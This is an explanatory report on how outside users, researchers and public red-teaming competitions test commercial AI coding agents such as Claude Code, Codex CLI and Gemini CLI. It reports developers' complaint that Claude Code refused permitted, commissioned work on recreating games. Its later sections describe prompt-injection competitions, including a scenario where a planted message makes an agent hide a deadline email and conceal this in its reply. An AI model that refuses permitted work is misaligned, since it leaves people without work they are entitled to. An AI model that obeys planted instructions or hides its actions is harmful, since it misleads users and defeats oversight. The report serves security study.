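# Outside Communities as Testers and Critics of Commercial AI Agent Products

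## What outside communities can see and do with a commercial AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. By June 2025 the three largest AI laboratories each offered an agent for programmers that works in the terminal, the text window where a developer types commands: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about such tools, had expected terminal agents to remain a niche interest, but changed his mind after hearing from many people who spent hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code.

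Many users of commercial AI agents can read code and write precise bug reports. Together with independent developers and security researchers, they form an outside community of people who test or discuss a product but are not employed or commissioned by its maker. Outside oversight is their work of finding faults in the product and getting them corrected. Much of it is unplanned scrutiny, which the maker did not invite, schedule or limit. Outside oversight depends first on how much of the product outsiders can see.

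### The parts of an agent

An AI agent can take actions, while a chatbot only produces text. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, reserves the term "autonomous AI agent" for software in which a language model keeps a record across interactions, plans several steps ahead, calls external tools and can act without a person approving every step.

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same six components in the documentation of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When a developer asks the agent to repair a failing test, for example, the user interface takes in the request. A context component combines it with relevant code, a description of the available tools, and the system prompt, which contains the maker's standing instructions to the model and comes before anything from the user. Another component sends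 this text to the model, usually on the company's servers, and handles the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the tool component checks and routes it, and an execution component runs the command and captures the output. A memory component records which files have changed and which errors have occurred. The output goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and it includes everything in this cycle except the model and the servers it runs on. According to Google, Gemini CLI's harness consists of a client program and a local core, which manages the tools and sends requests to the remote model. A harness can also be used with a different model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes programmers who saved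 money by connecting Claude Code to models from other companies, including OpenAI. A bad result may come from either the model or the harness, and a user looking for faults sees only their combined behaviour.

The harness also determines how much damage a mistake can do. Li and colleagues point to the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources, and the ability to act on outside services. An agent with all three is open to prompt injection, in which it mistakes text in a file, web page or message for an instruction. Prompt injection may cause a chatbot to give an offensive answer, but it may cause an agent to leak a file or change a system setting.

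Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's internals or the company's servers. They can only send the model inputs and study its outputs. A harness on the user's own computer is more accessible, since the user can watch which commands it runs and which files it changes, and can read its source code if the maker has published it. Some system prompts are also public. A copy of the Codex repository's contents at TechDevNotes lists separate prompt files for several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so anyone can compare their instructions.

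Where the harness runs can matter as much as its licence. ChatGPT Work runs the whole Codex harness on a virtual machine in OpenAI's cloud, according to Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, in a podcast interview summarised in 龙's *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. Outsiders can read the published code, but they have no obvious way to confirm which version or settings are running on that machine.

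Company documents give outside communities limited information about agent safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 items of information for each of 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code. The researchers relied on public material and correspondence with the developers, and ran no tests. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 on safety (56%). Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

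### Four products compared

| Product | Is the code public? | Is the issue tracker public? | Who owns it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Yes | OpenAI |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Yes | Google |
| Claude Code | No; Anthropic reserves all rights | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenClaw | Yes, under the MIT licence | Yes | OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit |

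An issue tracker is a public list where anyone can report bugs and discuss them with the developers. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let anyone read, change and redistribute the code, including for profit, as long as they keep the required notices.

Codex has both open and closed components. OpenAI publishes the command-line tool, Codex CLI, under Apache 2.0, and also lists the development kit, the reusable "skills" and the base environment for cloud tasks as open. It lists the code editor extension and the web version as closed. OpenAI takes bug reports for all these components in the same public tracker, so outsiders can report faults in parts whose code they cannot read.

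Gemini CLI is still open source, but Google has narrowed who can use it. At the launch in June 2025, Google's *Gemini CLI* announcement said the open code would let developers check the tool's security for themselves. In May 2026 the company announced a successor, Antigravity CLI, and Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* said that Gemini CLI would stop serving individuals on 18 June, including subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans as well as people on free accounts. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences kept their access, as did holders of paid API keys (credentials that let a program call the model directly). The Register's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* quotes Dmitry Lyalin, a product manager at Google, as promising that the repository would stay under Apache 2.0 "with no changes". Brethof AI's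 *Gemini CLI review*, which its publisher last checked on 15 October 2026, confirms the licence and reports that weekly releases were continuing. The reviewers also got the tool to work with a free key, which Google's notice had not promised, though a single task used up the day's quota for one of the models. Antigravity CLI is closed and relies on what Google calls a "server-side harness", so outsiders cannot inspect that harness as they could Gemini CLI's code.

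Claude Code also has a public repository, so it is easy to mistake for an open-source program. Zhang and colleagues do so when they refer to the "open-source repositories" of all three tools. The repository, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, offers plugins, a place to file issues, and Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, which lists changes by version. The program itself is marked "All rights reserved" in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page, and its use is subject to the company's terms. Outsiders could read the harness only because Anthropic accidentally exposed its source. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) recounts that on 31 March 2026 the company shipped version 2.1.88 with a file from which anyone could recover the source, some 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, and that copies spread within hours. The leak gave a detailed view of that version, but Anthropic had reached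 version 2.1.277 by 18 September, and the product has changed many times since the leak.

OpenClaw is an independent open-source project, included here for comparison with the three company products. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and works with models from several companies. Li and colleagues place it as high as the fourth of five levels of autonomy, at which an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out in full. According to OpenClaw Lab's *About OpenClaw*, the code is under the MIT licence, with public issues and discussions. OpenClaw names the non-profit foundation as its developer. The project's independence is limited because Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and still makes the project's decisions,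 "especially the technical ones", as OpenClaw said when it announced the foundation. OpenAI is also a major donor, and Steinberger leads a team there that works on shared improvements. OpenClaw is still useful for comparison because its harness is open and it has a long public record of vulnerabilities.

### Testing, critique and contribution

Outside communities test commercial AI agents, critique them and contribute to them. Testing means finding faults. Critique means arguing that a design or policy is wrong even if the product works as its maker intended. Contribution means supplying code or analysis that helps improve the product.

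In issue 593 on the Codex tracker, a user reported that the agent displayed the text of a code change without applying it. Zhang and colleagues count this as a functional bug, the type that made up 67% of the 3,864 reports they studied. Their data cover issues closed by 12 December 2025. The three trackers held 26,675 issues of all kinds, of which 14,804 concerned Claude Code. Of the 6,051 closed issues that carried a bug label, the researchers discarded more than a third as duplicates, obsolete reports, developers' own test entries or user mistakes. Sorting reports by validity and urgency, which developers call triage, is therefore a considerable task.

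Only 66 of the bugs in the study, or 1.7%, concerned security. This figure may understate how often outsiders find security flaws, because reports of them can go through private channels. Anthropic, for example, directs vulnerability reports to a private form run through the company HackerOne, and these would not normally reach a public tracker.

Claude Code's users criticized the agent in the autumn of 2026, when it began to refuse work on recreating existing games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports developers' complaint that the refusals extended to commissioned work and allowed no exemption; one developer called it "a blanket category rule against 'games'". No test could settle that dispute, because the developers objected to the rule itself. Google met a similar reaction when it replaced Gemini CLI. FOSS Force (2026), a publication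 on free software, called the move a "bait and switch", and some users accused the company of using volunteers' work to improve a closed product.

Google's Gemini CLI had taken in 6,000 pull requests from hundreds of contributors by May 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer with authority over the project accepts or rejects. Google's figure does not separate outsiders from its own staff, so the volunteers' share is unclear. Google also keeps some tasks for itself. Its *How to contribute* guide says the company will not accept pull requests for issues labeled "Maintainers only". Outsiders can also contribute without writing code. OpenAI, which accepts no outside code for Codex, asks users for root-cause analyses, which explain why a fault occurs.

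A company has to handle bug reports, proposed changes and policy complaints differently. Its engineers can check a bug report by reproducing the fault, and they can review a proposed change line by line. A policy complaint requires someone with authority over the policy to reconsider it, and that person may not read the issue tracker.

### Approval prompts and commissioned evaluations

The approval prompt is one of two other kinds of human control that are easy to confuse with outside oversight. Codex can ask the user's permission before it calls an app's tool whose description lists side effects, and OpenAI states that it always asks when the description marks the tool as destructive. Answering "no" prevents one action in one session but doesn't change the product for anyone else. Because the prompts depend on the tools' own descriptions, one may fail to appear when it should. A user who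 judges each request as it appears is unlikely to notice a missing one, but a tester who compares many tools might.

Contractors and government bodies also evaluate AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes AI red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that the failure can be fixed, as structured testing that usually takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's collaboration. Such evaluators may get access that the public lacks, for instance to an unreleased version, but they typically work within an agreed scope and schedule. Members of an outside community choose their own questions and schedule, but usually have only the released product to work with. The paper criticises current red-teaming for concentrating on models in isolation and neglecting the larger systems around them. Being limited to the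 released product has an advantage here, because ordinary users of Claude Code or Codex run the larger system every day.

### Four conditions for outside oversight

Outside oversight works only if outsiders can access the product, detect faults, report them, and get them corrected.

Access to an agent means being able to run it and, preferably, to read its source code. Companies can withdraw that access. After June 2026, hobbyists could still read all of Gemini CLI's source code but could no longer sign in with a personal Google account. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its usage restrictions on Claude Code without prior notice.

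Users can easily see when a command fails on the screen. A regression, a change that makes a product worse at something it did before, is much harder to detect if the only sign is that answers are somewhat poorer than last month. Because model outputs vary from one run to the next, Zhang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a bug only if it was part of a consistent pattern. A single user seldom has enough runs to establish a pattern. Anthropic has far more data, since it records whether users accept or reject the code that Claude Code proposes, along with the associated conversations. Outsiders can partly close this gap by pooling their reports.

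Users can pool their findings only if they can read each other's reports. Claude Code users can send a report straight to Anthropic with a command inside the program, or file it on GitHub, where other people can confirm it or add details. For security flaws, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Software may also handle a report without a person reading it. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* for August 2026 mention an automated "caretaker" that closes some issues by itself, and a change that makes it post a comment first.

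Outsiders are weakest at getting faults corrected. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation has to track a red team's findings, rank them by risk, make the repairs and verify that these cause no new problems, and that otherwise the exercise is merely a performance. The maker controls all of those steps. An open licence gives outsiders some leverage because they can fork the code, that is, copy it and develop their own version. As 龙 reports it, Sottiaux said that Codex supports rival companies' models because otherwise anyone could fork it, add ten lines and draw users away. But a fork can change only the harness. It cannot repair a model or reverse a change on a company's servers, and Gemini CLI's open licence did not oblige Google to keep answering requests from personal accounts. Users of Claude Code cannot lawfully fork it at all, so they can only try persuasion or publicity,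 or take their subscriptions elsewhere.

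## Why many outside testers should find more, and what limits them

Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how Linus Torvalds developed the Linux kernel in public during the 1990s, summarized the case for outside testing as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which he named Linus's law. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (2002), he also makes the more careful claim that if enough people test a program and work on it, someone will soon pin down nearly any problem, and someone will see how to fix it.

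Dealing with a fault involves noticing it, reproducing it, diagnosing its cause and fixing it, and different people can do these jobs. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

Having more testers helps most with noticing bugs, because each new user stresses the program in a slightly different way. It helps less with reproducing them. Raymond observed that users who do not know the source code take their own computer's setup for granted, so they leave out important details and seldom give reliable steps for reproducing a bug. Diagnosis is easier for people who can read the code and point to a suspicious line, as users of Codex CLI can. One bug may also cause different symptoms in different users' environments, and some symptoms may be easier to trace to their source than others. Raymond argued that finding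 such bugs depends more on luck than skill, so many people searching at once will do better than a few experts. Whether outside testers can also fix a bug depends on who controls the code.

Raymond also had to explain why a large group would not slow itself down. Fred Brooks, who wrote a well-known book on managing software projects, had warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the number of pairs who may need to talk among N people grows as N(N − 1)/2. For 200 people that is 19,900 pairs. Raymond replied that open projects have a small core, often of one to three developers, and a large "halo" of testers who hardly need to talk to each other. If 197 outsiders each deal with one of three core developers, only 200 pairs remain, though those three still have to read everything the outsiders send them.

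Making code public does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) accepted that open source is probably more secure if qualified people inspect all of it for security flaws, a demanding condition. *Is open source security a myth* cites a study of OpenBSD, a free operating system, in which half of the vulnerabilities present from the start remained for at least 2.6 years.

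### Evidence from Linux and from bug bounties

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They counted how many developers had changed each source file and checked which files later proved to have security flaws. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability than the rest. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were also more likely to be vulnerable. This second result favours Linus's law, because it suggests that the groups would have gained from seeing more of each other's work.

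Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), updated the kernel data with flaws reported up to February 2010. Of the 10,454 files that 557 developers changed in the 16 months before the release, 284 proved vulnerable. Among files changed by nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the others. However, the files with nine or more developers made up only 9.5% of all vulnerable files. Meneely and Williams (2010) added the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark, and found that in all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to have a vulnerability.

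These studies are weaker evidence against outside testing than they look. The researchers counted people who changed the code, and a change, unlike a bug report, can introduce a flaw. Difficult files may also need more developers in the first place, and the researchers could count only flaws that somebody had found. The result applies more directly to the volunteers who send pull requests to Gemini CLI than to the users who complain about it.

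A later study of Google's Chromium browser measures Raymond's "eyeballs" more directly, by counting reviewers. In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped to review security fixes. Maintainers may simply have asked for more reviewers on risky files, but the second finding suggests that reviewers' security experience matters.

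Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, give a more direct test. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. The number of bugs found rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers found about 12.6 times as many bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues took this as support for an older theory that each tester has particular skills and habits, soon finds the bugs these can uncover, and leaves others for people who work differently. They therefore advised companies to recruit new researchers rather than try harder to keep those who had already done well.

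In the same data, discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined roughly as time to the power of −0.4, so the rate after ten weeks was about 40% of the rate after one. Rewards rose for later finds, but too slowly to offset the falling odds of finding another, so researchers did better by switching to other programmes. In the simplest of the paper's statistical models, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

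The data do not prove that adding researchers helps find more bugs. Programmes with many bugs to find may attract more researchers, which would produce the same curve even if adding researchers did not help. The data also cover only rewards for valid reports, so they leave out the work of rejecting bad reports and the hours researchers spent searching, for which Maillart and colleagues had no reliable measure.

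### Anderson's equivalence argument

Some outsiders who look for flaws are attackers. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, concluded that under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from a model of how software becomes more reliable. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and the remaining bugs are harder to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the failure rate of a large system is therefore about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Anderson then supposes that bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code, and cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

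When λ = 4 and *K* = 1, if defenders test an open program for 10,000 hours, an attacker will need about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. If the program is closed, the defenders' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,500 hours with the source, so an attacker who had the source would need about 2,500 hours. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works four times as slowly, so λ cancels out and the attacker again needs about 10,000 hours.

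The cancellation happens only if the system has many independent bugs, people find them at random, and the maker fixes them immediately. Testers and attackers must also have had the same access all along. If a closed program's source code leaks, as Claude Code's did in March 2026, attackers may gain a temporary advantage because outside testers had previously worked without the code.

Anderson was mainly interested in how real systems depart from these conditions. Vendors do not fix bugs at once. According to one study, IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's own team once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame. Bugs are not independent either. Few outsiders had looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, but after researchers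 published the first attacks in 2000, others soon found many more. Prompt injection may behave similarly, since one successful trick gives testers ideas for others.

Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a thousand.

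Even so, the model gives good reason to use outside testers for closed products. Staff may test a product for months with access to the source code, but if tens of thousands of outsiders then try it, their combined effort soon outweighs the staff's, even at λ = 100. Anderson adds that testers on the vendor's payroll are often much worse at finding security flaws than rivals or ambitious students. But more users do not necessarily mean more testing. When Anderson wrote, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux. If testing grew in proportion to users, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, yet both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year.

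### How many sessions reveal a small fault

The advantage of numbers is easiest to calculate for noticing. Suppose that users complain about 2% of their sessions with an agent when nothing unusual is wrong, and that a new bug raises this to 2.4%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The measured rate varies by chance, and its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a complaint rate *p* and *n* sessions. A cautious tester might wait until the rise of 0.4 percentage points equals three standard errors, a threshold that chance alone would cross about once in 740 checks. This requires

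*n* = 9 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.004² ≈ 11,000 sessions.

Staff who run 500 sessions a day need 22 days to collect about 11,000 sessions, while users who run 50,000 a day need about five hours. Even with that many sessions, the tester will catch the bug only about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured rate below its true value as above it.

Less convenient assumptions raise the number quickly:

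| Situation | Sessions needed | At 500 a day | At 50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug adds 0.4 points to a known rate of 2% | 11,000 | 22 days | 5 hours |
| Bug adds only 0.2 points | 44,000 | 88 days | 21 hours |
| Nobody knows the normal rate, so testers must measure it too | 24,000 before and 24,000 after | 48 days each | 12 hours each |
| Testers come in groups of 100 with similar habits | 66,000 | 131 days | 31 hours |

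The last row assumes a correlation of just 0.05 between the complaints of any two sessions in the same group. If a hundred people learned to use an agent from the same tutorial and give it the same kind of task, the hundredth session adds little to what the first few showed. Anderson describes the extreme case, in which one person tests a program until it seems very reliable and a second person then quickly finds several bugs.

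A drifting complaint rate is a more serious problem, because adding users does not fix it. Complaints may rise after a price increase, a wave of beginners or a critical news story. If such events typically move the daily rate by 0.2 points in either direction, a rise of 0.4 points is only twice the normal drift, and even a million sessions in one day would not make it clearer. Waiting helps if the drift is independent from one day to the next, in which case three days at 50,000 sessions a day are enough to detect the rise. Waiting does not help if the rate is climbing steadily for some other reason. Even Anthropic, with all its usage data, has struggled to tell real faults in Claude from ordinary complaints.

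### What it costs to sort the reports

Many users can notice a fault at the same time, but their reports all go to the same small team. If a maintainer needs four hours to check each report, a hundred reports take 400 hours. That is 10 hours of checking for each real flaw if 40 of the reports are valid, and 80 hours if only five are.

The average time per valid flaw can hide how little the extra reports add. Suppose a project spends four hours on each report and receives 100 reports with 40 valid ones, then another 100 with only five. It takes under 18 hours per valid flaw overall, but 80 hours per valid flaw in the second batch. The maintainers might reasonably ignore that batch, but they would miss five real flaws. Faster rejection changes the result more than almost anything else. If the maintainers could dismiss each invalid report in half an hour and still gave valid ones four hours,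 the second batch would take 13.5 hours per valid flaw.

If fifty people report the same fault, that is good evidence that it is real and widespread, but someone has to recognise that the fifty reports describe one fault.

### What agents change

Most of this theory concerns programs that do the same thing each time they receive the same input, but an agent may act differently each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a variation that would only change the wording of a chatbot's answer may lead an agent to call a different tool or edit a different file.

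Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs with the same setup. They tested three models in two harnesses on the same 500 programming tasks, running each combination ten times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory remove the randomness, did not make the results more stable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on 37% of the tasks.

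When an agent's results vary between runs, outside testers can reproduce a fault only some of the time. If a fault makes an agent fail in one run out of five, a maintainer who tries the user's steps three times will see no failure about half the time, and may close a valid report. Users can make the opposite mistake and blame an update for failures that were due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a change of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole 500-task benchmark, and a change of one point about 36. That is about 4,500 and 18,000 attempts, far more than most individual users could afford.

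Newer models' results also vary between runs, though some vary much less. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested coding agents on series of ten requests to change a web application, and repeated the full test three times for commercial models. The standard deviation of the grade was only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the 0.001 gap between those two was too small to be meaningful. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Averages over many tasks can also hide large variation on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents do office work in business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, even though the testers reset the software to the same state each time.

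An agent's behaviour also depends on the user's setup. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists API settings, rules for retrying failed requests, time limits and outside services among the sources of variation, and a coding agent also responds to the files and tools on the user's machine. This makes a diverse crowd more valuable and vague reports a bigger problem. Suppose a bug affects one unusual setup, which accounts for 1% of sessions, and raises the complaint rate there by 40 percentage points. Across all users it adds 0.4 points, and finding it takes the 11,000 sessions calculated above. If reports name the setup, ten sessions with that setup are enough to raise suspicion, because about four will draw a complaint where 0.2 would be normal. Staff who all use standard company laptops may never see the bug.

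Finally, the maker can change the model or the server side of the harness without the user installing anything. If the company first sends an update to 10% of its users, any fault in it raises the overall complaint rate by only a tenth as much as it would in a full release. In the earlier example, the rise shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04 points, and outsiders who pool all their sessions need 1.1 million of them to detect it, or 22 days at 50,000 a day. The company knows who received the update, so it can look only at those users' 5,000 sessions a day and collect the 11,000 it needs in just over two days.

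Remote control shortens one of the delays that worried Anderson, since a repair on the server reaches every user at once, without a patch to install. It also prevents outsiders from comparing the current service with an earlier one. A user who suspects that an agent has become worse can reinstall an old version of Codex CLI, but it will still run on the current servers.

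## Public red-teaming competitions and commissioned penetration tests

The results of a red-teaming competition are less uncertain than ordinary bug reports because the organiser gives every participant the same tasks, records failed attempts as well as successful ones, and applies one set of rules to decide which attempts succeeded. In a penetration test, a specialist team attacks a product with its owner's permission to find out how far an intruder could get. Product makers usually agree to both kinds of testing in advance.

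### The agent-hijacking competition

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped analyse a public competition in "agent hijacking", its name for prompt injection against agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

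*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted on its website with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Each scenario began partway through a task, such as sorting a user's email, repairing code or approving bookings on a website. The participant could write part of one item that the agent was about to read, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, that action was to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the agent's summary.

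In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. Gray Swan added the second test because users tend to read the final reply rather than the long record of an agent's steps. Concealment also limits what outside communities can find, because users can't report attacks they don't notice.

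After removing exact duplicates, Gray Swan counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a graphical screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Gray Swan had based the coding scenarios on real sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these may look more like the examples in the models' safety training.

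Successful attacks on Opus 4.5 were unevenly spread over the scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against the model in 37 scenarios (the results leave out four from a preliminary round), and 24 scenarios ended without a success. If participants had divided their attempts equally and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have ended that way. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but much of the model's weakness probably lay in a minority of tasks, and Anthropic could learn more from the 13 scenarios where attacks succeeded than from the overall success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios.

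Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, without the decline that Maillart and colleagues found in bug bounties. The counting rules explain at least some of this difference. A bounty programme normally pays for a bug once, but Gray Swan counted a new success whenever the text differed at all from earlier ones. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so the competition found far fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses.

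A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of them a single person had written every attack. This suggests that a large crowd is useful partly because it is more likely to include a few unusually good testers.

### Transfer between models and the link with capability

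Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on other models rarely succeeded on Opus 4.5, and none of those taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL did. A company with little time for testing would therefore do well to start with attacks that had worked on the most robust models.

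Some attacks failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded. The competition judged each attack only once per model, so its results could not show which attacks work reliably and which work only occasionally.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found a weak and statistically insignificant correlation of −0.31. But with 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant by the usual standard, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the three Claude models, the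 more capable ones were harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

They also call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew the target action, and real attackers seldom know so much. But the rates are averages over every draft by every participant, including beginners, so a skilled attacker might do much better.

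The results also apply to models more than to products. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that some of them place around their models, and it ran most of the models without extended reasoning. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore describes the model in a simulated harness and may not hold for Claude Code. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, making it harder for participants to favour any company.

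### The 2025 competition and newer models

Gray Swan had already run a larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants could attack an agent by talking to it directly or by planting instructions in material it would read. They could win by making it leak private information, give prohibited content, adopt a forbidden goal or take a forbidden action.

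| | Zou and colleagues (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The last row does not show that security stood still, because the later competition used newer models, allowed only planted instructions and usually required concealment, and the two papers calculate their rates differently. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives an overall rate of 12.7%. On their measure, planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The rate for planted instructions is more worrying for coding agents, which constantly read files and web pages that their users did not write.

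In 2025, participants made every model fail on every type of behaviour they targeted. This study, like the later one, found only a limited link between capability and robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

Gray Swan turned the successful attacks from both competitions into benchmarks so it could test later models without holding a new contest. The choice of attacks greatly affects the score. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the rate was 2.5% when Gray Swan reran attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a third test, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts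 succeeded 63% of the time.

Newer Claude models have done much better on these fixed sets of attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, they scored so close to perfect on the 2025 competition's benchmark that the later competition's benchmark replaced it. In September 2026, Anthropic published Gray Swan's results for Claude Fable 5.1 on the newer benchmark. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the best result for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

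These scores are biased because participants tailor their attacks to the models in front of them. A model used in a competition therefore tends to do worse on the resulting benchmark than one that was not, so Anthropic left such models out of its comparison. Scores also change with the benchmark's contents. TechFeed gave a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in August, but Anthropic's September report gave 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and requiring testers to leave more of its filters on.

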